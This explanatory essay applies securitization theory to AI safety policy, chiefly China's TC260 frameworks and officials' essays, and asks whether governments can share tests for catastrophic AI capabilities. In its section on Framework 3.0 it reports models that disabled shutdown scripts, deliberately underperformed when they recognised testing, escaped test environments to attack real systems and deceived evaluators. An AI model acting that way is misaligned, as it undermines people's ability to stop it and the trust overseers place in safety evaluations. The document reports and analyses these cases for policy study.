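# How governments decide what counts as an AI safety threat, and whether they can share tests for catastrophic capabilities

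## Securitization theory and the parts of an evaluation standard

Officials in China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all say they want artificial intelligence (AI) to be safe, but they often mean different things by it. Some mean protecting citizens' rights, others the stability of the state or the survival of the human species. Some see the danger in terrorists using capable chatbots, others in foreign laboratories, large numbers of false videos or machines that nobody can switch off. The Chinese word anquan (安全) adds to the difficulty because it covers both "safety" and "security". Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic capabilities, which are abilities that could cause or enable mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, severe cyberattacks or escape from human control. Whether governments can share those tests depends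 partly on whether they must first agree on what the threats are.

Securitization theory is the branch of political science that studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, outlined it in a 1989 working paper. In 1998 he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde published the full version in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The three were colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, so their approach is called the "Copenhagen School". Scholars then disagreed over whether security studies should keep to armies and wars or add poverty, migration and the environment. According to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, Wæver warned that this widening would continue until security included all of politics. He proposed studying what people do when they call something a security problem, leaving aside which dangers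 are real.

### From a statement to a securitization

In the 1998 account, a securitizing actor declares that something poses an existential threat to a referent object, the thing the actor says must survive. The actor also claims that the threat justifies measures outside the ordinary rules of politics. If the relevant audience accepts this, the issue becomes securitized. The size of the danger does not by itself determine whether this happens. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year. Societies tolerate the accidents but have suspended civil rights and gone to war over terrorism.

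Suppose a technology minister tells her parliament that within two years any small group with a downloaded AI model will be able to make a virus that kills millions. She says ordinary legislation would take four years, so from next month the government must be able to seize and examine any model before its release without a court order. In securitization theory, the minister is the securitizing actor, the country's population is the referent object, and the parliament is the audience. The threat is the model in the hands of the small group, and the extraordinary measure is seizure without a court order.

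Juha Vuori (2024) lists seven elements in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, three of which concern the setting. Felicity conditions are the rules an utterance must satisfy to count as the act in question. Facilitation factors make acceptance more or less likely. For example, a recent epidemic would help the minister, while a reputation for false alarms would hurt her. Functional actors, such as AI companies and newspapers in this case, influence the outcome but are not the speaker, the threat or the referent object.

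So far the minister has only made a securitizing move. If the parliament votes her the power, AI has been securitized. If it sends the matter to a committee and passes a normal licensing law three years later, the move has failed, but AI has become a bigger political issue. The 1998 book, which sorts issues into non-politicized, politicized and securitized, would class it as politicized. If the minister had only asked companies to publish their test results, she would not have made a securitizing move, however frightening her description of the virus. Readers of official documents on AI therefore need to look for a claim to exceptional measures as well as alarming language.

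Securitization theory is weakest on acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) shows how little the original authors said about it. They required a threat to gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but nobody knows quite how to measure resonance. One scholar discussed in the paper proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British prime minister Tony Blair obtained Parliament's formal agreement without the public's moral support. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers someone to act. In the invented case, that audience is the parliament, whatever the opinion polls show.

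An accepted securitization may still turn out badly as policy. Vuori gives the example of the American "war on terror", which allies, competitors and even some enemies accepted as a description of the world. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of American dominance, and revelations about torture and surveillance damaged the country's reputation. Similarly, a government could persuade everyone that AI threatens the nation and then test models badly.

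### Where the force comes from

Wæver took the core of the theory from John L. Austin, a British philosopher who noticed that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married. Austin separated the act performed in saying something, such as warning or promising (the illocutionary act), from the effects of saying it, such as fright (the perlocutionary act). Wæver placed the political force of security in the illocutionary act. On this reading, the minister has already changed the situation by speaking, because she has committed herself to the view that survival is at stake. If the parliament accepts this view, the state gains new rights and AI companies gain new duties.

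Thierry Balzacq, the best-known critic of this reading, thinks it gives the speaker too much credit. In his sociological version, securitization is a strategic practice whose outcome depends on the circumstances, the audience's dispositions, and the power of both speaker and audience. Metaphors, images, emotions and policy tools also influence the outcome. Other sociological writers go further and study security measures that hardly anyone announces. Baele and Thomson cite border fences, links between police and other databases, and new specialist agencies. An AI parallel would be a testing office that acquires staff with secret clearances and early access to unreleased models while its public statements remain bland.

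Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, defends the older reading. He grants that context matters, since speaker, hearer, time and place belong to any speech act. But he argues that if context produces securitization, nobody is responsible for it. He also objects that the political, social and historical factors around any one case are endless, so a theory that lets them determine the result makes it virtually impossible to compare cases. Researchers can work out what a speaker does in saying something from the words and the conventions that govern them, but not whether the words persuaded anyone.

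Speeches, laws and standards are at least partly public under all four governments, so a careful reader can identify securitizing moves in them. The same texts are poor evidence that audiences accepted those moves. Showing acceptance requires evidence from votes, budgets, new offices and the daily practice of testers, which the sociological camp has long asked for. The two readings disagree about what securitization is, but a comparison of the four governments can mostly use the first to find the moves and the second to judge whether they were accepted.

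### States without a parliament to persuade

The minister in the invented example had to get around a parliament and courts. Some critics conclude that the theory works only in democracies, because a dictator can simply use force and has no democratic process from which to remove an issue. Balzacq once suggested that securitized issues have to be parliamentary ones. Vuori (2011) observes in *How to Do Security with Words* that this requirement would leave Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China without securitization.

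Vuori's reply starts from the fact that no government rules by coercion alone. Even tyrants need people to carry out their orders, and authoritarian governments usually present repression as a necessity that some threat has forced on them. They also have rules to break, such as a moral code or the supposed infallibility of the leadership, even if they lack democratic procedures. But Vuori concedes to the critics that in a revolutionary socialist state the struggle against enemies can be ordinary politics, and that security talk there may serve some purpose other than justifying an exemption from the rules.

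Three years earlier, in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, Vuori (2008) had begun to separate those purposes by dividing the speech act into parts. In Vuori's analysis, every securitization contains a claim (this threatens something that should survive) and a warning (it will happen unless someone acts). A third act follows, which varies with the speaker's purpose. Wæver's original theory covers the case in which the speaker requests permission for something in the future. The table lists all five purposes Vuori distinguishes, with invented AI examples.

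| Purpose | Act that follows the claim and warning | What the speaker needs | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an issue onto the agenda | Urging or proposing | A convincing argument | Biologists urge the government to test models for help with viruses |
| Legitimating future acts | Requesting | A convincing argument | The minister asks for the power to seize models |
| Deterrence | Declaring | Formal authority | A ministry declares that it will treat the release of such a model as an attack on the state |
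| Control | Requiring | Formal authority and a reason | A ruling party requires every laboratory to report its work on such models |
| Legitimating past acts | Explaining | A convincing argument | The police explain why they closed a laboratory last month |

A speaker securitizes an issue by making the claim and the warning, and can do so without using the word "security". Vuori illustrates the first purpose with a 1947 statement by the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a group under Albert Einstein. The scientists claimed that atomic bombs had become cheap to make in large numbers, that no military defence against them existed and that other nations could rediscover the secret. They warned that preparing for atomic war would ruin the social order and that a war would destroy civilization. Then they urged international control of atomic energy and, eventually, the abolition of war.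 They held no office with the power to bring about these changes, so they could only try to put them on the agenda of people who did.

The reply answers the objection in principle, but some of the difficulty remains in practice. Vuori himself cites studies of Algeria, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan in which researchers struggled to tell who was securitizing what, and with what success, because decisions were made in private. He describes the Chinese Communist Party as similarly secretive about its political processes. Outside readers can therefore often establish that Chinese officials made a securitizing move and what purpose it probably served. They will be much less certain than in a country with recorded votes about whether the relevant audience accepted it, and sometimes about who that audience was.

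### When humanity is the referent object

The atomic scientists spoke for "our civilization". In 2009, Buzan and Wæver named this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as humanity as a whole. Their four proposed examples were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. All macrosecuritizations make a universal claim, which may concern an ideology that is supposed to suit everyone, the superior rights of one group, the existing international order, or physical survival. A warning that people could lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result makes a claim about physical survival.

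Vuori notes two ways in which speech about global security differs from speech about national security. Most countries have laws on national emergencies, and an official who invokes one gains powers automatically. A declaration of a global emergency seldom has that effect. Global security speech also tends to hide its author. National security openly serves one nation, whereas a speaker for humanity appears to have no particular interest at stake. When a state speaks in this way, Vuori regards it as a bid for a leading position among the great powers, and one that can fail if the others do not respond. (Nathan Sears, a political scientist, has studied why such moves so often do fail.)

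A government faced with someone else's macrosecuritization can adopt the language and translate it into its own policies, try to change what the language means, keep the issue on the agenda as ordinary politics (which Vuori calls macropoliticization), or try to get it off the agenda. China's response has varied by issue. Its government opposes nuclear weapons and calls for their abolition, but Vuori looked for Chinese arguments that these weapons physically threaten humanity and found none. On climate change, a 2008 government white paper spoke of "a common concern of mankind" and of threats to life and property, but Vuori did not count it as securitization because the measures in it were energy saving, technology and international cooperation. Any official text that mentions AI and humanity together can be tested the same way, by looking at the measures it proposes.

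Desecuritization is the reverse process, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined as taking issues out of emergency mode and returning them to the normal bargaining of politics. Wæver described three ways to do it: not talking about the issue in security terms in the first place, responding to a threat in ways that do not alarm others into responding in turn, and moving a securitized issue back into ordinary politics. He generally preferred desecuritization to more security because emergency powers shut down argument. But Critical Legal Thinking reports that some critics consider the climate crisis dire enough to deserve securitization, and people who fear an AI catastrophe could make the same case.

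If officials write a technical standard that turns a fear of engineered viruses into a test with a pass mark and a reporting form, they may move the issue from emergency politics to administrators. The standard may equally become a tool the state later uses to justify an exceptional measure. The outcome depends on what the standard contains.

### The layers of a standard

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. For biological weapons, the simplest kind is a set of exam questions on laboratory work. A more expensive kind compares two groups of people on the same practical task, where one group has the model and the other has only a search engine. The difference between their results shows how much the model helps. Testers also try to get around the refusals that developers train into their models. A low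 score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

"A shared standard" can mean agreement on anything from a list of worries to a common rule for banning models. It helps to divide a standard into five layers, a division made for this reference rather than taken from the securitization literature.

- The hazard is the harm that the standard covers, for instance help with making biological weapons.
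- The test task is what the testers give the model to do.
- The measurement protocol fixes how they run and score the task: how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, whether its refusals are switched off and who marks the answers.
- The threshold is the score at which the result counts as alarming.
- The consequence is what somebody must then do about it.

The protocol can greatly change the result, even when the model and the questions are the same. Suppose a model answers each question correctly on 20 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt per question will report a score of about 20 per cent. A tester who allows ten, and counts a question as solved if any answer is right, will report about 89 per cent, because the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Sharing questions is therefore of little use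 to two governments unless they also agree on a protocol.

Suppose officials in State A fear that a lone attacker will kill many citizens, while officials in State B fear above all that an epidemic would cause panic and discredit the ruling party. Their referent objects differ, but both states want to know whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. They agree to use the same 200 questions about laboratory faults and the same protocol, and a new model scores 40 per cent.

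| Layer | State A | State B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Help with making biological weapons | Help with making biological weapons | Yes |
| Test task | 200 questions on laboratory faults | The same 200 questions | Yes |
| Measurement protocol | Ten attempts, refusals switched off | The same | Yes |
| Threshold | 50 per cent, the average score of specialists | 30 per cent, the score of science graduates with a search engine | No |
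| Consequence | The developer must add safeguards and inform the government | The state forbids public release | No |

Both governments accept the figure of 40 per cent, but State A allows the model to be sold without further conditions and State B forbids its release. Two states might also sign a declaration that names the hazard and share nothing else, or attach the same consequence to tests they keep secret from each other.

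### Two expectations about shared tests

This reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions. One is that different threat constructions block shared standards. If officials see a rival state as the threat, or as the likely winner of a dangerous race, they will want to hide what their own country's models can do, and a joint test would reveal it. Good test questions on weapons are also sensitive, since they show what an attacker would need to know. A government may also distrust a proposal because of who makes it. Vuori observes that accepting or refusing another power's macrosecuritization shows which side one is on, and that either choice has drawbacks. A government could reject a good test "for humanity" because it sees the test as a bid for leadership.

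The rival expectation is that states can share a test while fearing different things. A score of 40 per cent is the same whatever the reason for running the test. The war on terror is a loose precedent. After September 2001 the Chinese government described separatists in Xinjiang, its far western region, as part of the worldwide terrorist movement that the United States was fighting. In August 2002 the United States and the United Nations put one Uyghur organization, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, on their terrorist lists. Vuori concludes that such a discourse can be politically useful to a state even without a common concern. The agreement was narrow, because Washington found the other groups on China's list ineligible. It also concerned a list of names, which is far easier to share than a laboratory protocol.

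The layers make these expectations testable. If the blocking expectation is right, governments with different referent objects should disagree at the early layers, over the hazard or the test task, and those with similar ones should agree on more layers. If states can share a test while fearing different things, governments with quite different fears should use the same tasks and protocols and disagree mostly about thresholds and consequences. A failure to share would prove little by itself, because two governments with identical fears could still disagree over company secrets or lack the staff to run the tests.

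## What Chinese officials and documents call a threat

Chinese officials can use the same word, *anquan*, for problems as different as a chatbot that invents facts and a foreign spy. The word occurs twice on the title page of China's main policy text on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee that writes China's AI safety standards. It means "cybersecurity" in the committee's full name and "safety" in the framework's title. The dangers that officials list under *anquan* are therefore a better guide to what they fear than the word itself.

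### Political security as the root

In April 2014 Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party and the state, set out the "comprehensive national security concept" (总体国家安全观). Xi named eleven kinds of security, including territorial, economic, cultural and environmental security, and officials have added others since. In Xi's formula the people's security is the purpose, political security is the root and economic security is the foundation. Political security means above all protecting the Party's leadership and the socialist system. Legislators wrote the formula into the National Security Law of 2015.

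On paper, then, security exists for the sake of ordinary people. But if the Party's rule is the root of security, whatever weakens the Party also endangers the people. Officials can therefore describe the threat from faked videos in the same words whether they want to protect citizens or the Party.

The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025) calls Xi's approach to governance "securitized" and places counterintelligence and surveillance at its centre. This raises a problem that Vuori conceded, that security talk can be ordinary politics in revolutionary socialist states. If nearly everything is already a security matter, adding AI changes little. A search for the word anquan would find securitizing moves in almost every Chinese policy text, so judging what officials treat as a threat depends mostly on the measures they propose.

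China's first international statement on the subject, the Global AI Governance Initiative, already treated both humanity and individual states as things to protect. The government wrote that AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity. It also opposed using AI to manipulate opinion or to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023, published by 网信中国, the cyberspace regulator's news account). TC260 wrote its frameworks to put this initiative into practice.

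### Security talk as mobilization

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argued that the central government securitizes AI, or presents it as a security matter, to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Beijing needs cities and firms to build laboratories and buy products, and a project that the leadership ties to national security is harder for them to ignore than an ordinary industrial plan. Zeng thought that old anxieties about technological weakness, the Party's concern for its own rule and competition with other great powers all encouraged the government to present AI this way.

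The evidence consists of official plans, leaders' statements and the debate around them. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan, the central document of its time, called AI a new focus of international competition. Zeng warned that talking about AI in terms of security may persuade people at home, but it encourages an inward-looking technological nationalism that could damage China's own aims for AI.

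Zeng's speakers want effort from their audience, whereas Wæver's original speaker wants permission to break a rule. In Vuori's list of purposes, asking for effort falls somewhere between urging and requiring. The idea is useful for reading later texts because China's leadership has no parliament to win over, and the idea suggests that the audience is instead the lower officials and companies whose work the leadership needs.

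The texts Zeng studied can show that leaders talked this way, but not that a mayor built an AI park because of the talk. Subsidies and hopes of promotion might have been enough. The threat in these texts is also mostly a shortage of AI, or rivals having more of it. The study appeared a year before ChatGPT and three years before TC260's first framework, so Zeng could not examine whether officials would come to treat AI itself as the danger.

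### Loss of control in three frameworks

TC260, a committee that works under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator, has published a version of its framework every September since 2024. The versions show which dangers the regulator wants developers to think about, though none of them is a law.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has a long list of risks, which starts with algorithms nobody can explain and ends with loss of control. It classes loss of control as an ethical risk, listed after discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education, and says AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The framework treats weapons as a more practical matter. It says AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons,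 so it recommends that developers keep sensitive data on these fields out of training and improve their ability to trace what customers use AI systems for.

A year later, version 2.0 made the scenario more precise. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the new text said that AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and only then start to gather resources, replicate itself and seek power. Version 2.0 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

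Xi discussed the subject at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), summarises the speech. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and said that the better it runs, the more promptly governments should improve their measures against loss of control. He said AI must "always remain under human control" and called on countries to build systems of law, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

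Two months later, TC260 copied this passage almost word for word into principle 1.5 of version 3.0. TC260 had already adopted the principle in 2025, before Xi's speech, but it is not known whether his speechwriters took it from the committee. An official who now dismisses loss of control as science fiction contradicts Xi, which was not true in 2024.

### Three texts from the autumn of 2026

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. The day before, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on AI risk in the cyberspace regulator's own magazine. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026), an essay on global AI governance, appeared in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") on 16 November. The table sorts the three texts by the elements of a securitizing move. None of them names an audience, so the audience column is an inference from where and how they appeared.

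| Text | Actor | Referent objects | Probable audience | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | TC260, under the cyberspace regulator | Citizens' rights, the public interest, national security, human survival | AI developers, operators and users; foreign standards bodies, since the document includes a full English version | Grading of risks, supervised trials, monitoring, emergency response, shared norms |
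| Chen's essay | The head of China's main intelligence service | The political system, critical infrastructure, secrets, China's access to technology | Officials who regulate AI and the internet | Security reviews, a supervision platform, new laws, research on chips and software |
| *Qiushi* essay | Qing Yuan, in the Party's leading journal | Humanity, public order in many countries, the interests of developing countries | Party officials; foreign governments at one remove | Gradual international cooperation, better technical tools for governance |

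### What version 3.0 contains

Principle 1.1 promises timely measures against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. In version 1.0, the same sentence listed three items, starting with national security. The new version adds humanity and reverses the order. It also drops a line about safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests from the opening list of principles. The new order may mean little, since the list could just run from the smallest group to the largest. The addition is harder to dismiss, because the committee now treats human survival as something that AI can endanger separately from the nation.

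Humanity is the referent object here, as in a macrosecuritization, but the measures are mild. Principle 1.1 first calls for an inclusive attitude to new technology. It then recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies may make mistakes without the usual penalties. The introduction to the principles makes innovation the first priority. TC260 has given administrators a list of things to watch, but by the test that Vuori applied to China's climate white paper, it has not securitized AI on humanity's behalf.

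The list has become more concrete since 2024. Section 2.1.1, on the safety of models, now includes models that break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators, hide their capabilities or refuse instructions. A box in the section gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after a user had told them to stop. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of isolated test environments and intruded into real outside systems to get a better score. The drafters conclude that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety evaluations.

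That last point would trouble testers in any country. If a model scores 20 per cent on a set of weapons questions because it has detected that it is being tested, the score is worthless as a measure of what the model can do.

The drafters also say that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could form an intention to attack a computer system to finish a legitimate job. In the preface, they say that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, so that each improvement speeds up the next. They write that whether the pace and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control "requires attention and vigilance". In version 1.0 they described loss of control entirely as a future risk, but in this version they tie it to things that models have already done.

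Section 2.1.4, on the safety of computing facilities, lists flaws and back doors in chips alongside the risk that "certain countries" will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools. Almost the same complaint appeared in 2024. An American official would classify this as a trade issue or military rivalry, but under anquan it belongs on the same list as a model that disables its off switch. If the two governments had to agree on the whole list before they tested anything, this item alone could stop them. They could still use a test of whether a model disables its off switch while they disagree about chips, because the test does not depend on that issue.

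In the introduction to the principles, the committee also calls for active research into consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but it proposes no test or limit there. In principle 1.4, it asks countries to coordinate technical standards more closely through forums such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Shanghai in 2026 at China's initiative. A foreign government that agrees with the committee about catastrophic risk could still hesitate to work through the organization because of where it is based.

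Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the cyberspace regulator's cybersecurity bureau, had previewed much of this at a press conference on 1 September. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang listed five AI risks. The second was a risk of "extreme loss of control" brought by a jump in capability. Wang cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents had escaped test environments and attacked real systems.

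The fifth risk was "technological hegemony", in which Wang included export controls and the fabrication of test reports on large models to smear other countries' technology. Wang named no particular report. This is the most awkward sentence in the Chinese material for anyone who hopes to share evaluations, because it puts other people's test results on the list of threats. Chinese officials would need to be able to check the results of any joint test for themselves.

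### The security minister's six risks

The Ministry of State Security runs China's intelligence services and secret police and reports to the Party's top political and legal body, as Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, explains. It has become more visible under Xi, and Greitens thinks it has probably gained influence too. What its minister writes about AI therefore counts for more than one official's opinion. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a financial news site, sets out Chen's six risks in this order:

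1. Political security. Hostile forces use faked audio and video, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. Chen calls this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
2. Cyberattacks. AI finds software flaws and writes malicious code so efficiently that attackers need less skill and money, which puts China's critical infrastructure at risk.
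3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign services use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries restrict exports and dominate industry standards in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions outrun the law and make it hard to assign responsibility.
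6. War. Whoever has the better algorithms for sensing, judging and striking controls the battlefield.

Chen's list omits loss of control and biological weapons. He almost certainly knew about loss of control, because his essay appeared in the magazine of the regulator that guided TC260's work, one day before the committee published a principle on preventing it.

Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of the cyber risk. The threat is what a foreign power could do with them. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), concludes that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

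The essay fits a pattern in the ministry's public statements, in which AI provides new examples of threats from mostly the same enemies. Liu, in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, reported that Chen wrote about AI-driven "cognitive warfare" in the same magazine in 2023 and called the internet rumour mill the most prevalent hazard. The ministry's article that November covered data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks, among others, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In September 2025, Chen called foreign suppression of Chinese technology the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity, according to Jiang's *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (2025). Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) outlines his April 2026 survey of threats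 to China, which begins with foreign-backed subversion and ends with the technology contest between great powers.

Chen's remedies are also familiar. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a national platform to supervise AI security and give early warning, more research on chips and basic software, and faster legislation. Chen claims that AI in hostile hands threatens the political system and warns that the attacks are already under way, but he does not ask anyone to suspend a rule. He may not need to, because his ministry already has sweeping powers. Zeng's account fits better, because Chen wants other departments and companies to put more work into a task he considers urgent, and perhaps to give his ministry a larger part in it.

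### Human survival in the Party's journal

Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* contains the starkest official-sounding sentence on AI from China so far. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion", and that a major risk "threatening human survival" might even arise. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, is looser than the English one. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of the reactions, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean only a burst of intelligence.

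The sentence ends a paragraph about dangers that cross borders. The paragraph first lists faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on the water and power systems of several cities, and military algorithms that could turn a misjudgment into a war. Qing Yuan calls the threat to survival "more alarming" than these, then writes that no single country can deal with such dangers alone.

Qing Yuan recommends better technical tools for identifying risks and a flexible, inclusive framework for cooperation, built gradually on four points from Xi's July speech. As jacquesthibs points out, the essay does not call for slowing development. Qing Yuan thus makes the claim and the warning of a macrosecuritization but then recommends more diplomacy, which amounts to what Vuori calls macropoliticization.

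Qing Yuan criticizes securitization almost by name, writing that "individual countries" have stretched security to cover all of AI (泛安全化), split the supply chain with export controls and bypassed the United Nations in favour of small groups of countries. Xi had already urged countries in July to oppose overstretching national security in AI. The complaint is strange because China's own concept of security covers culture and the environment. But it lets Chinese officials accept that AI is dangerous while rejecting the measures that Washington justifies by that danger.

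According to Qing Yuan, the essay's Party author, shared rules are difficult because Europe and America start from individual rights, while developing countries weigh those rights together with the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. Governments therefore draw ethical red lines in different places and have no basis for recognizing each other's schemes for auditing algorithms and grading risks. Mistrust between the great powers then holds up cooperation in several areas, including joint risk assessment. This argument is close to the expectation that governments can't share standards when they define threats differently. However, Qing Yuan blames much of the mistrust on American conduct, which can change faster than a political philosophy.

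The essay's authority is disputed. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, but jacquesthibs adds that others may read it as the journal's view and not as a change of policy. The journal's website, 求是网, ran the passage again on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece that covers the challenges but not the remedies.

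### Ministries that press control and ministries that press adoption

The offices behind these texts have different jobs, which helps explain why the texts differ. The Ministry of State Security hunts spies and guards the political system. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and works out how to supervise models and agents. It guided TC260 on version 3.0, and according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the bodies that helped with the drafting included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own data and technology centre. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that under these guidelines, developers must be able to discover improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

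China's economic agencies promote the adoption of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates it. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, by the blogger and translator Cowhig (2026), lists the programme's six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government area includes public safety and law enforcement, so the agencies most worried about AI are also among its intended users.

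The line between the camps is blurred. In Cowhig's translation, Chen himself calls for treating AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". TC260 puts innovation first in a document about safety. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article covering both AI safety and AI development. 光明网's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), a commentary on a state news site, praises a clause in the law for using AI to govern the risks of AI. No Chinese office has publicly said that the country should build less capable models. Officials disagree, mostly in private, about how much supervision should accompany rapid growth.

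The law and the guidelines are also the best evidence that officials accept the claim that AI is dangerous. Legislators and several agencies have acted on it, though through ordinary legislation and administrative rules.

### Beijing and the calls to slow down

In September 2026, American company leaders began to call for a slower pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI's capabilities were outpacing the safeguards and proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with him on pacing. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that China rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering". Rao (2026) observes in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed the idea while issuing warnings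 of its own.

*2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation showing that the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, relayed three Anthropic researchers' warning that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Within days, the same newspaper attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic. The two positions are compatible because Beijing objected to the remedy and the people proposing it. Amodei's plan left China out of the group that would coordinate, and a general slowdown would tend to preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead, which many in China believe is the United States. The reaction fits Vuori's account of how states respond to another power's macrosecuritization.

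China and the American laboratories agree to a fair extent about what the hazard is, but disagree about what a standard should require in response. A refusal to slow down is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials would refuse to measure the hazard.

### Whether catastrophic risk has become a separate concern

Many foreign observers hold that the Party sees every AI danger as a danger to itself. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, writes that the Party worries above all about what AI could do to its control over the political process. Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue machine does. On this reading, Chinese officials who talk about catastrophe are talking about regime security. The opposing view is that they now fear catastrophic capabilities in themselves, in addition to the older political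 dangers.

If officials treat catastrophic risk as part of regime security, they would describe a runaway model mainly as a danger to the Party and respond with tools of political control, such as reviewing what chatbots say. If they treat it as a separate concern, they would say that something other than the Party is in danger and propose measures that make sense even for a model that gives only politically acceptable answers.

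The regulator's documents support reading loss of control as a concern separate from the political ones. TC260 lists human survival separately, and none of the examples in its box is political. A model could repeat the Party line perfectly and still rewrite its shutdown script. The requirement that developers be able to block an agent and recover from its mistakes would not help police opinion either. Concern about loss of control has also grown over three years while the political fears stayed much the same, which would be odd if it were only a new name for them.

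Chen's essay supports the first reading only in part. It treats one catastrophic capability, AI-assisted cyberattacks, as a matter of regime and state security. TC260 describes such attacks as something any capable model might enable, whereas Chen focuses on two American models and the danger they pose to Chinese infrastructure. But he leaves out loss of control. If he had absorbed that fear into regime security, his list should include it in political terms. The essay also comes from the office whose job is to guard the political system, so it may not reflect the priorities of the whole leadership.

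Some writers combine the two concerns. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025) that scholars have wrongly treated AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng models the danger on the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which fits both concerns because it was a technical disaster that also did great damage to the standing of a ruling communist party. Weng proposes thresholds, planning for the worst case and spare capacity for errors, all taken from safety engineering. A state research project on national security law funded the work.

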